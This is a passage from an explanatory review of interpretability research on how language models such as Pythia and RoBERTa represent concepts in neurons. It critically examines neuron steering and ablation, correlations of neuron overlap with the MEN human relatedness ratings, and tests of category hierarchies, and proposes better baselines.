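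The comparison with random neurons is important because setting any neurons to zero does some damage. The comparison would be even fairer if the random neurons were normally as active as the chosen ones, since zeroing a very active neuron changes the model more. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of neurons removed, so it is hard to judge how concentrated the effect is in either model.

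Yao and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict brain scans of people who were processing language. For the angular gyrus, a region involved in processing meaning, removing the concreteness neurons lowered the prediction score by 0.042 with Gemma and by 0.010 with Qwen. Removing random neurons raised the score by 0.004 with Gemma and by 0.032 with Qwen. The gap between the two removals is about the same in both models, but in Qwen most of it comes from an unexplained improvement after random removal.

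Concreteness is a property of thousands of words, so these results don't apply directly to a concept such as "dog". They do show that the effect of removing neurons can differ greatly between two models of similar size. When Wilam removed neurons for Python constructs, the effects also ranged from almost nothing to very large.

### Why steering does not locate a concept

If forcing on 200 neurons makes a model write about birds, it is tempting to conclude that the concept "bird" is in those neurons. The way a transformer adds up its neurons' contributions shows why this doesn't follow. Forcing a set $S$ of neurons in one MLP block changes the residual stream by

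$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in S} (a_j^* - a_j)\, v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's normal activation, $a_j^*$ is the forced one, and $v_j$ is the vector the neuron adds. Later layers receive only the sum. Any other set of neurons that produced the same $\Delta$ would have exactly the same effect on them.

Many different sets of neurons can usually produce the same change in the residual stream. Each MLP block in GPT-2 large has 5,120 hidden neurons, but the stream they write to has only 1,280 entries. Even without the 200 best "bird" neurons, some combination of the others could generally produce the same change. Successful steering therefore shows that pushing the stream in a certain direction makes the model write about birds, but not that the model normally uses those neurons to do so.

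The sets of 500 neurons found from Spanish and from Chinese sentences share only a minority of their neurons, if the average overlap of one sixth holds for this pair. Yet forcing on either set for "joy" led the fully trained model to write enthusiastic English text. Either the shared neurons caused most of the effect, or largely different neurons produced a similar result. Forcing on the shared and unshared neurons separately would distinguish these explanations.

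Some units that detect a concept contribute little to steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found this for sparse autoencoder features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They amplified each candidate feature while the model processed a neutral prompt, and scored its effect on the output. Leaving out the features with low scores made steering work two to three times better. The AP search does not test how units affect the output, but attribution methods could help remove those with little effect from a set of "bird" neurons.

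Removing neurons has the opposite weakness, because other neurons can compensate for the loss. Even a large change in the output doesn't show that the removed neurons contained the whole concept. Even in Gemma, the correlation with human ratings was still 0.189 after the concreteness neurons were removed, so some of the information probably came from elsewhere.

The neurons shared by "dog" and "cat" raise the same problem. Even if forcing them on made Pythia write about animals of all kinds, the model could still represent the category "animal" in many other neurons, including some whose AP is too low for them to count towards the overlap.

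## Neuron overlap and human judgments of similarity

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared neuron overlap with human ratings of how closely the words in 1,000 pairs are connected. They used many pairs because the number of neurons that "dog" and "cat" share is hard to interpret without counts and ratings for other pairs. In the largest Pythia model, pairs that people consider more closely connected also tend to share more neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

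### How the comparison works

The researchers find the expert neurons for both words of a pair and compute their Jaccard overlap. An overlap of 0.2 has no counterpart on the scale of the human ratings, so they compare only the order in which the two measures put the pairs. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which for data without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. It is 1 if the orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

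Suppose people rank four pairs from most to least connected: dog–leash, dog–cat, dog–garden, dog–tax. Ranking them by neuron overlap swaps the first two. Two pairs are each off by one place, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The correlation is high even though only the neuron ranking puts the pair from the same category, dog–cat, first.

Jaccard overlap also depends on the sizes of the two sets. If one word has 1,000 expert neurons and the other has 4,000, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. This probably matters little here, because cosine similarity between the raw AP scores of all neurons has no such limit and agrees with the ratings about equally well.

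### What people rated

The ratings come from MEN, a dataset that Bruni, Tran and Baroni published in 2014. It has 3,000 pairs made from 751 English words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two pairs at a time and chose the one whose words were more closely related. Each pair appeared in 50 comparisons, and its score is the number of times workers chose it. "River" and "water" score close to the maximum, and "bakery" and "zebra" are at the very bottom.

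Fedzechkina and colleagues call the MEN scores similarity judgments, but the scores measure relatedness, which is any association in meaning. People rate "river" and "water" as highly related because rivers consist of water, although a river isn't a kind of water and the two don't belong to one category as "dog" and "cat" do. To agree with MEN, expert neurons have to overlap for things that occur together as well as for things of the same kind. This fits the overlap that Suau and colleagues found between "chair" and "floor".

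A high correlation with MEN is therefore weak evidence about categories. A model in which "dog" shared more neurons with "leash" than with "horse" could still correlate highly with MEN. SimLex-999 would be a better test of similarity, because its raters had to give low scores to words that are associated but not alike. One could also separate the MEN pairs whose words belong to the same category from those whose words merely occur together, and check whether ranking pairs by neuron overlap places either group too high.

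A 2023 study by Digutsch and Kosinski gives some reason to expect models and people to differ here. It compared GPT-3's embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent words or texts) with data on how quickly people recognize a word after seeing another. The patterns were broadly alike, but similarity in meaning predicted GPT-3's results better than association did, and it mattered more for GPT-3 than for people.

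### Correlations for the three Pythia models

Fedzechkina and colleagues used MEN's 1,000 test pairs and took the pairs for their pilot study from the rest of the dataset. The table gives their end-of-training results from the first version of the paper (February 2025), with expert neurons selected at an AP threshold of 0.5. The figure for embeddings is the highest they found.

| Measure | Correlation with MEN |
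|---|---|
| Neuron overlap, Pythia 70M | 0.70 |
| Neuron overlap, Pythia 1B | 0.77 |
| Neuron overlap, Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| Embeddings of single words | 0.25 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

Of the five thresholds tested, 0.5 gave the best agreement with human judgments. At higher thresholds the models differed more, and the larger ones agreed better with people. Many pairs in the smallest model then have an overlap of zero, so the measure can't rank them against each other. If 90% of the pairs were tied at zero, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.52, even if the other 10% were the pairs people rated highest and neuron overlap ranked them perfectly.

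The figure of 0.84 needs some explanation, because it isn't the agreement between two ordinary raters. Each worker saw a different selection of pairs, so Bruni and colleagues had no way to compute that. Instead, two of them rated all 3,000 pairs on a separate scale. The average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the workers' scores, but their correlation with each other was only 0.68. If both agreed with the workers equally well, each of them alone would have had a correlation of about

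$$0.84 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.68}{2}} \approx 0.77$$

Pythia 1B agrees with the crowd about as well as one careful person does, but the average of two people does better than all three models. Whether the neurons reach the human level therefore depends on whether the standard is one careful person or the average of two people.

A model's similarity scores and one person's ratings may correlate equally well with the average human ratings but differ from them on different word pairs. The person's deviations are probably a mixture of personal associations and carelessness. The model's could be systematic, for instance if it ranked all pairs such as "dog" and "leash" too low. Listing the pairs with the largest differences would reveal such a pattern, which a single correlation can't show.

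Fedzechkina and colleagues strengthened their claims in later versions. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they compare expert neurons with sentence embeddings as well as word embeddings, and report that the neurons match the level of agreement between people. In the 2026 journal version, they report that expert neurons also outperform sparse autoencoder features. Neither abstract gives correlations, so the numbers in the table are not evidence for the stronger claims. In the February version, the best model reached 0.79, against 0.84 for agreement between people.

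### The comparison with word embeddings

The first version's title, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, is based on the gap between 0.79 and 0.25. To get the embeddings, Fedzechkina and colleagues gave Pythia each word on its own and took the vector from the final hidden layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between each word pair's vectors. They expected expert neurons to do better because the expert-neuron method can separate the senses of a word.

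The embeddings had several other disadvantages. Each set of expert neurons was identified using 1,400 sentences, while each embedding came from a single word without context. The final layer is also an odd place to look for a word's meaning, because the model uses the vector there to predict the next token. When a text starts with "dog", that vector should reflect which tokens tend to follow "dog", and these may be quite different from the ones that follow "puppy".

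Cosine similarity can make this worse, because transformer vectors often have a few very large entries that can dominate the result. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 although they agree only in their first entry. Subtracting the average vector, or using a middle layer, might raise the embeddings' score considerably.

Word embeddings generally score much higher than 0.25 on MEN. In *Don't count, predict!* (2014), Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski evaluated embeddings that a small network learned by predicting words from their neighbours. Each word had one fixed vector that didn't separate its senses, and the best version scored 0.80. Pythia's low score therefore shows that its final-layer vectors are a poor source of word meaning, but not that single neurons are a better source than vectors or that separating senses improves the match with human judgments.

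Raw AP scores also match human judgments well. A list of AP scores for all neurons is itself a long vector, so much of the advantage must come from computing the scores over many sentences and with a contrast between concepts, and little from selecting a small group of expert neurons.

A closer baseline would use the same information as neuron overlap. For each concept, one could average Pythia's vectors over the 400 positive sentences, subtract the average over the negative ones, and compare the resulting directions. The sentence embeddings in the later versions are somewhat similar to this baseline, especially if each concept's embedding is an average over the same 400 sentences.

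### How much the sentences contribute

Even this comparison would leave out the simpler possibility that the overlap comes from the sentences themselves. Mistral-7b, a far more capable model than Pythia 70M, wrote them. Its sentences about rivers surely mention water often, so a neuron that detects only the word "water" could pass the threshold for both concepts. River and water would then share a neuron because Mistral associates them, and Pythia would only need to recognize a word.

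One could measure this without using Pythia at all:

1. For each concept, count how often every word appears in its 400 sentences.
2. Give less weight to words that are common in the sentences for all concepts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts for each MEN pair.
4. Correlate these similarities with the human ratings.

If the word counts reached 0.75, Mistral's text alone could account for most of the match, and the neurons would add little. If they reached only 0.4, there would be a much stronger case that Pythia's own representations contribute to the match. The count would be worth repeating without the two words of each pair, since each may appear in the other's sentences.

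*Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) made a similar comparison between human judgments and descriptions, using images. It collected free-text descriptions of the images from online workers, converted them into vectors with BERT, and used the similarity between the vectors to estimate how similar people would find the images. A good prediction therefore reflects both the workers' descriptions and BERT's embeddings of them. Likewise, a good prediction from neuron overlap reflects both Mistral's sentences and Pythia's neurons.

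The first Pythia checkpoint gives some evidence against the simple version of this explanation. After one training step, the correlation between neuron overlap and MEN was not statistically significant in any of the three models, although the sentences were the same as at the end of training. So the sentences alone are not enough to produce the match. But an almost random network is also bad at picking out individual words, and the comparison doesn't show whether Pythia had to learn anything beyond picking out words to produce the match.

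### An easy test

Even the neurons of Pythia 70M, a very small model, reach 0.70. The match with people also begins early, around training step 4,000 of 143,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too simple to distinguish between models. They also point to earlier work by Muttenthaler and colleagues, mostly on image models, in which the training data and objective affected agreement with people but model size did not. A harder test would help to decide between these two possible explanations.

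The range of the pairs makes a high correlation easier to reach. Bruni and colleagues chose them to cover all levels of relatedness, because random pairs of words would nearly all have been unrelated. Suppose that a measure could tell only whether a pair belongs to the more related or the less related half, and ordered the pairs within each half at random. Its correlation with the human order would be 0.75. If it could sort the pairs into $k$ equal groups but knew nothing about the order within them, the correlation would be

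$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

which is 0.89 for three groups. A measure that simply gave every pair in the upper half the same score, and every pair in the lower half another, would reach 0.87 because the ties do less harm than random guesses. That is higher than the agreement of 0.84 between people.

The calculation shows that a measure can reach a correlation of 0.79 while capturing almost none of the finer order, although the neurons surely don't work this way, since real measures make errors of all sizes. The obvious next step is to compute the correlation within narrower ranges, for instance only among the 250 most related pairs. People also agree less about such pairs, so the neurons' correlation would have to be compared with human agreement over the same range.

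### Other comparisons of representations

Studies of whole representations have found similar agreement. In 2023, Gammelgaard, Christiansen and Søgaard tested whether language models arrange concepts in the same way as WikiData, a large public database of facts compiled by many contributors. They compared four families of models with three sets of vectors computed from the database. Larger and better models matched it more closely, whereas size had only a small effect on results on MEN. However, WikiData records what is true of things, which may differ from how people judge their similarity.

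In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025), Ningyu Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of presenting words in isolation. They had a model work out a word from a description of the concept, after showing it a few examples of the task. They used the model's internal state at that point as its representation of the concept. These representations predicted human similarity judgments and were also related to patterns of brain activity. The result is for whole vectors rather than selected neurons, and it makes it harder to argue that embeddings themselves fail to capture human concepts.

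*LinEAS* (2025) presents a method that learns to rescale and shift a model's activations so that the model's output expresses a concept. For 83 MEN word pairs made from 94 concepts, the paper measures how similar the shifts learned for the two words are and correlates this with the human ratings. It reports a strong correlation, and a stronger one when the method is restricted to changing fewer activations.

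This method selects changes by their effect on the model, whereas AP measures only detection. The result therefore suggests that closely related concepts also need similar interventions. However, the sample has only 83 pairs, so an observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 0.80. Learning an intervention also requires example text for each concept, and shared words in that text could contribute to the correlation too.

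### Typicality within a category

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues tested whether language models group words into the same categories as people and whether they reflect how typical people consider each member. They used the cosine similarity between the models' word vectors and typicality ratings from classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The vectors broadly recovered the human categories but only weakly reproduced the order from typical to atypical members.

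Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test with a measure much closer to the overlap of expert neurons. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active on the word. If the model split a word into several tokens, they combined the features active on those tokens. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active features for two words. Their main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, with an autoencoder of about 16,000 features.

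To test for categories, they used only the overlaps to sort the words into as many groups as there are human categories. They compared these groups with the human ones by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The feature sets did no better than the model's ordinary vectors, and in many settings their best score was below the best for word embeddings.

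The typicality test ranked the members of each category by their feature overlap with the category's name and compared this ranking with the human typicality ranking. If the overlaps followed human judgment, "robin" would share more features with "bird" than "penguin" does. In most categories, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. The overlaps agreed better with the cosine similarities between the same model's vectors than with human judgments, so they measure something systematic about the model.

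The MEN test could easily miss this kind of mismatch. "Bird" is closely related to both "robin" and "penguin", and a measure can put both pairs near the top of a list of 1,000 without reliably putting the two in the right order.

The evidence on neurons is only indirect, because Bolik and colleagues didn't test them. They also used only one short sentence per word, a weakness shared by the embedding baseline in the Pythia study. Combining the features of several tokens could also add noise. A word split into three tokens will tend to have a larger feature set than a one-token word, which lowers its possible overlap with "bird" regardless of its typicality. But Shani and colleagues averaged over tokens instead and still found only weak agreement, so how tokens are combined can't be the whole explanation.

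Running the Pythia procedure on the same categories would be straightforward. It would require sentences for "bird" and for each kind of bird, and then a comparison of the neuron overlaps with the typicality ratings. The sentences would need some care, because model-written ones may include the fact that penguins can't fly, or use the word "bird" more often for robins than for penguins.

### When a description changes the set

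Bolik and colleagues also examined the more basic assumption that a set of active units works like a list of a thing's properties. If features were simply a list, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add features for the colour and leave those for the shovel in place, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

They first confirmed that this can happen in an artificial setting where they knew the true features. Sufficiently wide autoencoders produced roughly the expected union of the two sets. Among 30,000 snippets of natural text from the Pile, a snippet's neighbours by overlap often shared a recognizable topic, such as political conferences.

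For the main test, they wrote 200 series of phrases in which up to five adjectives came before a noun. They recorded the features active on the noun each time and computed the share of the original features that had disappeared:

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

Here $S_0$ is the set for the noun alone and $S_k$ is the set after $k$ adjectives. If 50 features are active for "shovel" and 20 of them are inactive for "yellow shovel", $R_1$ is 0.4. This measure is better for this purpose than Jaccard overlap, which would fall to 50/60 (0.83) even if all 50 features stayed active and 10 new ones became active.

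They found a substantial mismatch between how much people thought the concept had changed and how much the feature set changed. Some autoencoders can't simply add a feature to the list, because their design fixes the number of active features and each new one has to displace another.

Expert neurons should be less sensitive to a single adjective, because each set depends on 400 different sentences. The problem could return if the sentences for a concept mostly describe it in one way. If most of the shovels in Mistral's sentences were in gardens, for example, the set would correspond to "garden shovel" and might overlap with the set for "flower" more than people's ratings would suggest.

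### Answers that vary with the task

Researchers can also ask a model directly how similar two things are. This tests the model's behaviour but doesn't show which neurons produce the answer. Ogg et al. (2024) gave language models the same kind of task as human participants and found that GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments.

They also compared individual participants with one another. People differ in their judgments, and a model that simulates a group of participants should show similar differences. No model reproduced both the range and the median of agreement among the human participants. The MEN ratings, by contrast, are totals over many workers, so a model can match them closely without representing any particular person's concepts.

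A bigger problem is that a model's answers may depend on how one asks. In 2023 Suresh and colleagues used three standard methods from psychology to estimate how people and models organize the same concepts. They collected direct similarity ratings, choices of which of two things is more like a third, and judgments about the features of things. For people, the results were much the same across methods, languages and cultures. For models, each method on its own gave a fairly human-like structure, but the structures from different methods agreed less with one another for a single model than they did for people.

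Earlier studies that Fedzechkina and colleagues review found similar instability. Shaki and colleagues reported that GPT-3's agreement with people was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and Misra and colleagues found that BERT's agreement depended heavily on context.

An equivalent test for neurons would estimate the overlaps in several ways and compare the results. One could select the neurons once with Mistral's factual sentences and once with its stories, or once by AP and once by their effect on the output. If the pairs ranked in much the same order each time, the structure would reflect the model more than the method.

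### Sensory and motor features

A rating of relatedness combines everything people know about two things, including how they look and smell and what people do with them. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues separated these aspects. They compared published human ratings of about 4,442 words with models' answers to similar questions. The ratings covered properties such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each of the senses, and how much they use particular parts of the body to interact with it.

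The models matched people best on properties that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on sensory properties, and worst on motor ones. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual properties, which suggests that part of the gap comes from information missing from text.

These results give a reason to doubt that a high correlation with MEN covers all aspects of a concept, although they concern answers and don't show which properties Pythia's neurons represent. "Flower" and "petal" occur together in many sentences, so a model can learn that the two are closely related without learning anything about how a flower smells or how it feels to pull off a petal. One could look for the same gap in neurons by having people rate how similar things smell, or how similar the movements people make with them are, and correlating each set of ratings separately with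 neuron overlap.

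## Category hierarchies in shared neurons

The MEN ratings mix similarity with association, so a high correlation with them doesn't show whether concepts share neurons by category. In 2020, Suau and colleagues found examples of sharing by category and by association. For each of eight word senses, they listed the five concepts whose top 1% of units in RoBERTa large overlap most with that sense's top 1%. Two of the lists appear below. Entries that name two senses are homograph concepts.

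| Closest to "chair" (a seat) | Overlap | Closest to "phone" (the device) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| table (furniture) | 0.458 | subscriber | 0.423 |
| bed | 0.361 | talk | 0.344 |
| cup | 0.341 | need (two senses) | 0.328 |
| table (furniture or data) | 0.336 | user | 0.321 |
| floor | 0.328 | message | 0.320 |

Two random sets of about 2,212 units each, the size used here, would share about 22 units, an overlap of 0.005. "Chair" and "table" share about 1,390. We would expect this if units followed categories, and "bed", another piece of furniture, comes next. But "chair" also shares about half of its units with each of "cup" (1,125) and "floor" (1,093), which aren't furniture. Since 1,390 and 1,093 add up to more than 2,212, at least 271 units belong to all three of "chair", "table" and "floor". Those units can't respond only to furniture, unless the sentences about floors often mention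 it.

The list for "phone" contains no other device. "Computer" and "camera" were both among the 1,641 concepts, and WordNet classifies both phones and cameras as "equipment", but neither concept can overlap with "phone" by more than 0.320, or it would be on the list. People who use phones and the things they do with them rank above other devices. The list for "suspension", in the chemical sense, is closer to a category. The nearest neighbour is "solution" (0.492), another kind of mixture, and "material", "powder" and "crystal" are also in the top five.

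No single overlap value marks two concepts as belonging together. "Floor" ranks fifth for "chair" with an overlap of 0.328, while "industry" ranks second for "market" (in the sense of a product's customers) with only 0.221. A value of 0.005 is unrealistically low for unrelated concepts, because some units may respond to a common property, such as being a physical object. The average overlap between all pairs of concepts would be a better baseline.

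Suau and colleagues describe these overlaps as evidence that models learn related concepts together. They examined only fully trained models, so the overlaps don't show when or how the models learned these concepts. Their list of concepts also lacks "furniture", so the results can't show whether "chair" and "table" share units with that category. The list does include "bird" and "duck", and "metal" and "lead", but they don't report the overlaps for these pairs.

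### Adding the category to the comparison

Fedzechkina and colleagues made this comparison for ten categories in Pythia. They found the expert neurons for each category word and for four of its members. They then calculated how many of the neurons that all four members have in common also belong to the category:

$$H(C) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2 \cap E_3 \cap E_4 \cap E_C|}{|E_1 \cap E_2 \cap E_3 \cap E_4|}$$

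Here $E_1$ to $E_4$ are the sets of expert neurons for the members and $E_C$ is the set for the category. Suppose "dog", "cat", "cheetah" and "horse" have 200 expert neurons in common, and 85 of these are also expert neurons for "animal". $H$ is then 85/200, or 42.5%. The other 115 neurons pass the detection threshold for all four animals but not for "animal".

The researchers wrote the lists by hand rather than taking them from WordNet. WordNet classifies a bookshelf as a kind of shelf and a shelf as a kind of support, so "bookshelf" doesn't come under "furniture".

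In Pythia 12B at the end of training, $H$ ranged from 32.31% for occupations to 75.76% for sports, with animals at 42.46%. These figures and the results for the two smaller models in the table come from the 2025 version of the paper. The last column gives the smallest counts that produce the percentage for the 70M model.

| Category | Members | 1B | 70M | Smallest counts, 70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
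| animal | cat, dog, cheetah, horse | 61.09% | 100.00% | 1 of 1 |
| clothes | jacket, jeans, shirt, sock | 56.67% | 56.00% | 14 of 25 |
| colour | red, blue, green, black | 64.71% | 52.00% | 13 of 25 |
| furniture | chair, bookshelf, table, couch | 71.96% | 75.00% | 3 of 4 |
| occupation | doctor, teacher, driver, musician | 15.38% | 14.29% | 1 of 7 |
| organ | heart, kidney, lung, brain | 55.38% | 45.00% | 9 of 20 |
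| sport | golf, racing, gymnastics, swimming | 74.27% | 85.71% | 6 of 7 |
| subject | mathematics, geography, biology, chemistry | 77.54% | 75.86% | 22 of 29 |
| vegetable | carrot, potato, pumpkin, corn | 77.89% | 68.00% | 17 of 25 |
| vehicle | bus, tank, motorcycle, bicycle | 83.54% | 100.00% | 1 of 1 |

For comparison, Fedzechkina and colleagues shuffled the lists in two ways. The first baseline combined a category with random words, such as "animal" with "jacket", "doctor" and "red". The second combined it with the members of a different category, such as "animal" with "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". In Pythia 12B, every baseline value was below 15%, and the difference from the real lists was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The shuffling sometimes produced a correct combination by chance, so the true baselines are probably a little lower.

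The second baseline is more informative because it keeps a group of related words together and changes only the category. A neuron that responds to almost any sentence would therefore raise this baseline as much as it raises the real figure. In the 1B model, the baseline was between 1% and 3% for every category, so such neurons explain very little of the result.

A weakness of the first baseline is that four unrelated words share few neurons. Several of its values are 3.33%, 1.67% or 1.11%, which are the averages 30 random lists would give if one list scored 100%, 50% or 33.3% and the rest scored zero. If the values arose this way, some of them may depend on one or two neurons in a single list.

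### Small counts

The same problem affects the real lists in the smallest model. The published tables give only percentages, but these limit the possible counts. For example, 85.71% must be 6 of 7 neurons or a larger pair of numbers that rounds to the same percentage, such as 12 of 14.

All ten figures for the 70M model match fractions with a denominator of 29 or less. Fewer than 3% of all percentages with two decimals match such a fraction, so ten matches would be extremely unlikely if the members shared hundreds of neurons. The 100% for animals could come from a single neuron. The same figure was 0% at step 4,000, and the change may only mean that one or two neurons crossed the threshold. The 0% could also mean that the four animals had no expert neurons in common.

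Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that the results for the largest model look much like those for the smaller ones. Occupations come last in all three models, but the figure for animals falls from 100% in the smallest model to 61.09% in the next and 42.46% in the largest. The 100% figure is too uncertain to tell whether this is a trend.

The low figure for occupations may be due more to the word "occupation" than to the category. People usually call medicine or teaching a "profession" or a "job", and "occupation" can also mean military control of a territory, although the prompts specified the intended sense. Repeating the test with "profession" would show how much the result depends on the label. The figures also depend on how many expert neurons each category word has, because a larger set will contain more of any other set by chance. Without these counts, the difference between 32% and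 76% is hard to interpret as a difference in how well the model organizes the two categories.

### Changes during training

The study reports $H$ at four checkpoints. The table shows the two larger models and the categories with the lowest, highest and most variable $H$ in Pythia 12B.

| Model and category | Step 1 | Step 512 | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, animal | 0% | 0% | 62.81% | 42.46% |
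| 12B, occupation | 0% | 0% | 16.30% | 32.31% |
| 12B, sport | 0% | 0% | 75.42% | 75.76% |
| 1B, animal | 0% | 0% | 84.06% | 61.09% |
| 1B, occupation | 0% | 23.08% | 16.67% | 15.38% |
| 1B, sport | 0% | 0% | 81.40% | 74.27% |

After one step, every figure was zero except those for colours in the two larger models. Organs and school subjects were among the first categories to rise. By step 512, organs had reached 14% and school subjects 33% in the 12B model, while seven of the other eight categories were still at zero. These two may have risen early because sentences about hearts and lungs, or about biology and chemistry, share many words, which a model can learn to recognize before it has learned much else.

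Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the hierarchy as stable from about step 4,000. By then all ten categories in the 1B and 12B models were well above their baselines, and they remained so. The figures themselves were much less stable. In the 12B model, the figure for animals fell by a third and the figure for occupations doubled. In the 1B model, the ten figures changed by an average of 10 percentage points, and animals dropped from first place to seventh. There are no results for this test between steps 4,000 and 143,000, so it is unclear whether the figures changed gradually or fluctuate throughout training.

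The percentage can fall without the link to the category weakening. The smallest counts that give 62.81% and 42.46% are 76 of 121 neurons and 76 of 179. The drop would therefore occur if the four animals kept all 76 neurons they shared with "animal" and gained 58 others. Dogs, cats, cheetahs and horses are all four-legged mammals with fur, so a model that learns more about them could well develop neurons for those traits. The real counts may be larger, and the "animal" set may have shrunk instead. Readers could tell these cases apart if the counts were published.

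### What a high or low percentage means

Most of the domains can be recognized from the Jaccard overlaps between pairs of words from the lists. This supports the claim that the neurons group words in roughly the way people do. It is harder to establish whether the neurons also form a hierarchy.

Members of a category overlap more with each other than with the category itself. "Vehicle" overlaps with all four vehicles, but less than "motorcycle" overlaps with "bicycle". "Dog" likewise overlaps more with "cat" than with "animal". The researchers suggest this may be because two members occur in more similar contexts than a member and its category do. This seems plausible, since sentences about animals in general might mention species and habitats, while sentences about dogs and cats are more likely to be set in someone's home.

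The same pattern could appear in a perfect hierarchy. Suppose that "dog" and "cat" have 250 neurons each and share 150, and that "animal" has 50 neurons, all among those 150. Both members then have every general trait of animals, as they should. The overlap is 150/350, or 0.43, between "dog" and "cat", and 50/250, or 0.20, between "dog" and "animal". $H$ for these two members is only 33%, because dogs and cats have much in common besides being animals.

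$H$ can also be high without any such nesting. If "dog" and "cat" shared only 10 neurons, and all 10 were in an "animal" set of 1,000, $H$ would be 100%. Yet 99% of the neurons for "animal" would be missing from at least one of the two. A second measure, which divides by the size of the category's set, would detect this:

$$G(C) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2 \cap E_3 \cap E_4 \cap E_C|}{|E_C|}$$

$G$ is 100% in the first example and 1% in the second. Calculating it requires no new experiment, because the sets of neurons that determine $H$ also determine $G$.

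Neither measure reliably shows which of two concepts is the broader one. A one-sided count, as described earlier, would compare the share of "animal" neurons that also respond to dogs with the share of "dog" neurons that also respond to animals. But if $A$ and $D$ are the two sets, the ratio of these shares is

$$\frac{|A \cap D| / |A|}{|A \cap D| / |D|} = \frac{|D|}{|A|}$$

The comparison therefore shows only which word has more expert neurons. That number could depend on how general the concept is, but also on how varied its probe sentences are. If researchers assign every concept the same number of neurons, as Suau and colleagues did, the two shares are always equal.

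### The missing comparison with related words

Both baselines use words unrelated to the category. They show that "animal" shares more neurons with four animals than with four garments, but almost any word connected with animals might pass this test. For example, horses, dogs and cats aren't kinds of farm, but sentences about farms often mention them, so "farm" might have as many of the neurons these animals share as "animal" does.

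The overlaps in RoBERTa make this a serious possibility. There, "phone" shares more units with "subscriber" than with "camera", and "chair" shares nearly as many with "floor" as with "bed", so association alone can produce large overlaps. Those results come from another model and a different way of choosing the units, so they don't show that the same is true of Pythia.

A fair comparison word would have to be related to all four members of the category. "Farm" is a poor match for "cheetah", so "zoo", "fur" or "tail" might be a stronger test. Researchers could use "road" for vehicles, "hospital" for organs and "classroom" for school subjects. The choice shouldn't depend on their intuition. They could ask people to rate how closely the category name and each candidate are related to the four members, then pick a candidate with about the same average rating as the category name. Both words would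 also need the same number of expert neurons, because the larger set has an advantage.

Suppose 85 of the 200 neurons common to the four animals are in the "animal" set. If the "zoo" set contained 80 of the 200, the test would provide hardly any evidence of a category, because a word merely associated with animals would match almost as many. If it contained only 15, the neurons would distinguish being an animal from being connected with animals. Reporting how many neurons are in each set but not the other would help, because the 80 and the 85 might be mostly the same neurons or largely different ones.

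Broader category names in the probe sentences could still bias the comparison towards "animal" over "zoo". The comparison should exclude any sentence about an animal that contains either word.

### Tests for category neurons and levels

One could also test the 85 neurons directly. If they represent the category, they should respond to animals not used to select them, such as owls, trout and ants, even in sentences without the word "animal". They should not respond to sentences about an empty barn. Neurons for mammals would respond to a new mammal but not to an owl, and neurons for pets would respond to a hamster but not to a wolf. These tests would also give some information about direction, because a neuron for animals in general should respond to owls, while a neuron specific to owls should respond to few other animals.

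A simpler version of this test would add an owl and a trout to the list of members. The neurons shared by all six animals could no longer depend on fur or four legs, so a larger proportion of them should also belong to "animal". If the proportion didn't rise, the neurons shared by the original four were probably not a mixture of general animal neurons and mammal neurons.

Fedzechkina and colleagues describe their result as "reconstructing human concept organization" in the abstract of the revised paper. A strict reconstruction would start from the overlaps alone, whereas $H$ requires someone to supply the category and its members first. Wilam used the stricter approach for Python constructs, sorting them by shared neurons into between 2 and 32 groups. For each category, Wilam then measured the share of a group's members that belong to that category and compared it with the share under 1,000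 random shuffles of the labels. The 50 words in the Pythia lists would be enough for a similar test. Ideally, the test would also include words such as "saddle" and "garage" to see whether they are grouped with the animals and the vehicles.

Testing for nested levels would require word lists that cover at least three levels, such as dog breeds, other mammals and other animals. "Collie" should then overlap most with "poodle", less with "cat", less again with "owl" and least with "jacket". The overlaps should also fit a tree. In a strict tree where the overlap of two words depends only on the smallest category that contains both, the two lowest overlaps among any three words are equal. For example, "jacket" overlaps equally with "dog" and "cat", and less than they overlap with each other. Real overlaps will never match exactly, but researchers could count how often they come close and compare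 this with overlaps from shuffled lists. Associations would tend to break the rule. If "horse" overlaps strongly with both "saddle" and "cat", but "saddle" and "cat" hardly overlap, no such tree can represent all three overlaps.

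## The WordNet hierarchy in directions and learned features

The Pythia study tested ten hand-made categories and a single step of inclusion, whereas WordNet has tens of thousands of noun meanings at many levels. Researchers who test models against WordNet have mostly used directions or sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. One reason is that the search for expert neurons needs hundreds of sentences for every concept, while a researcher can compute a direction from a list of words, which WordNet supplies. Ready-made autoencoders are also available for several open models.

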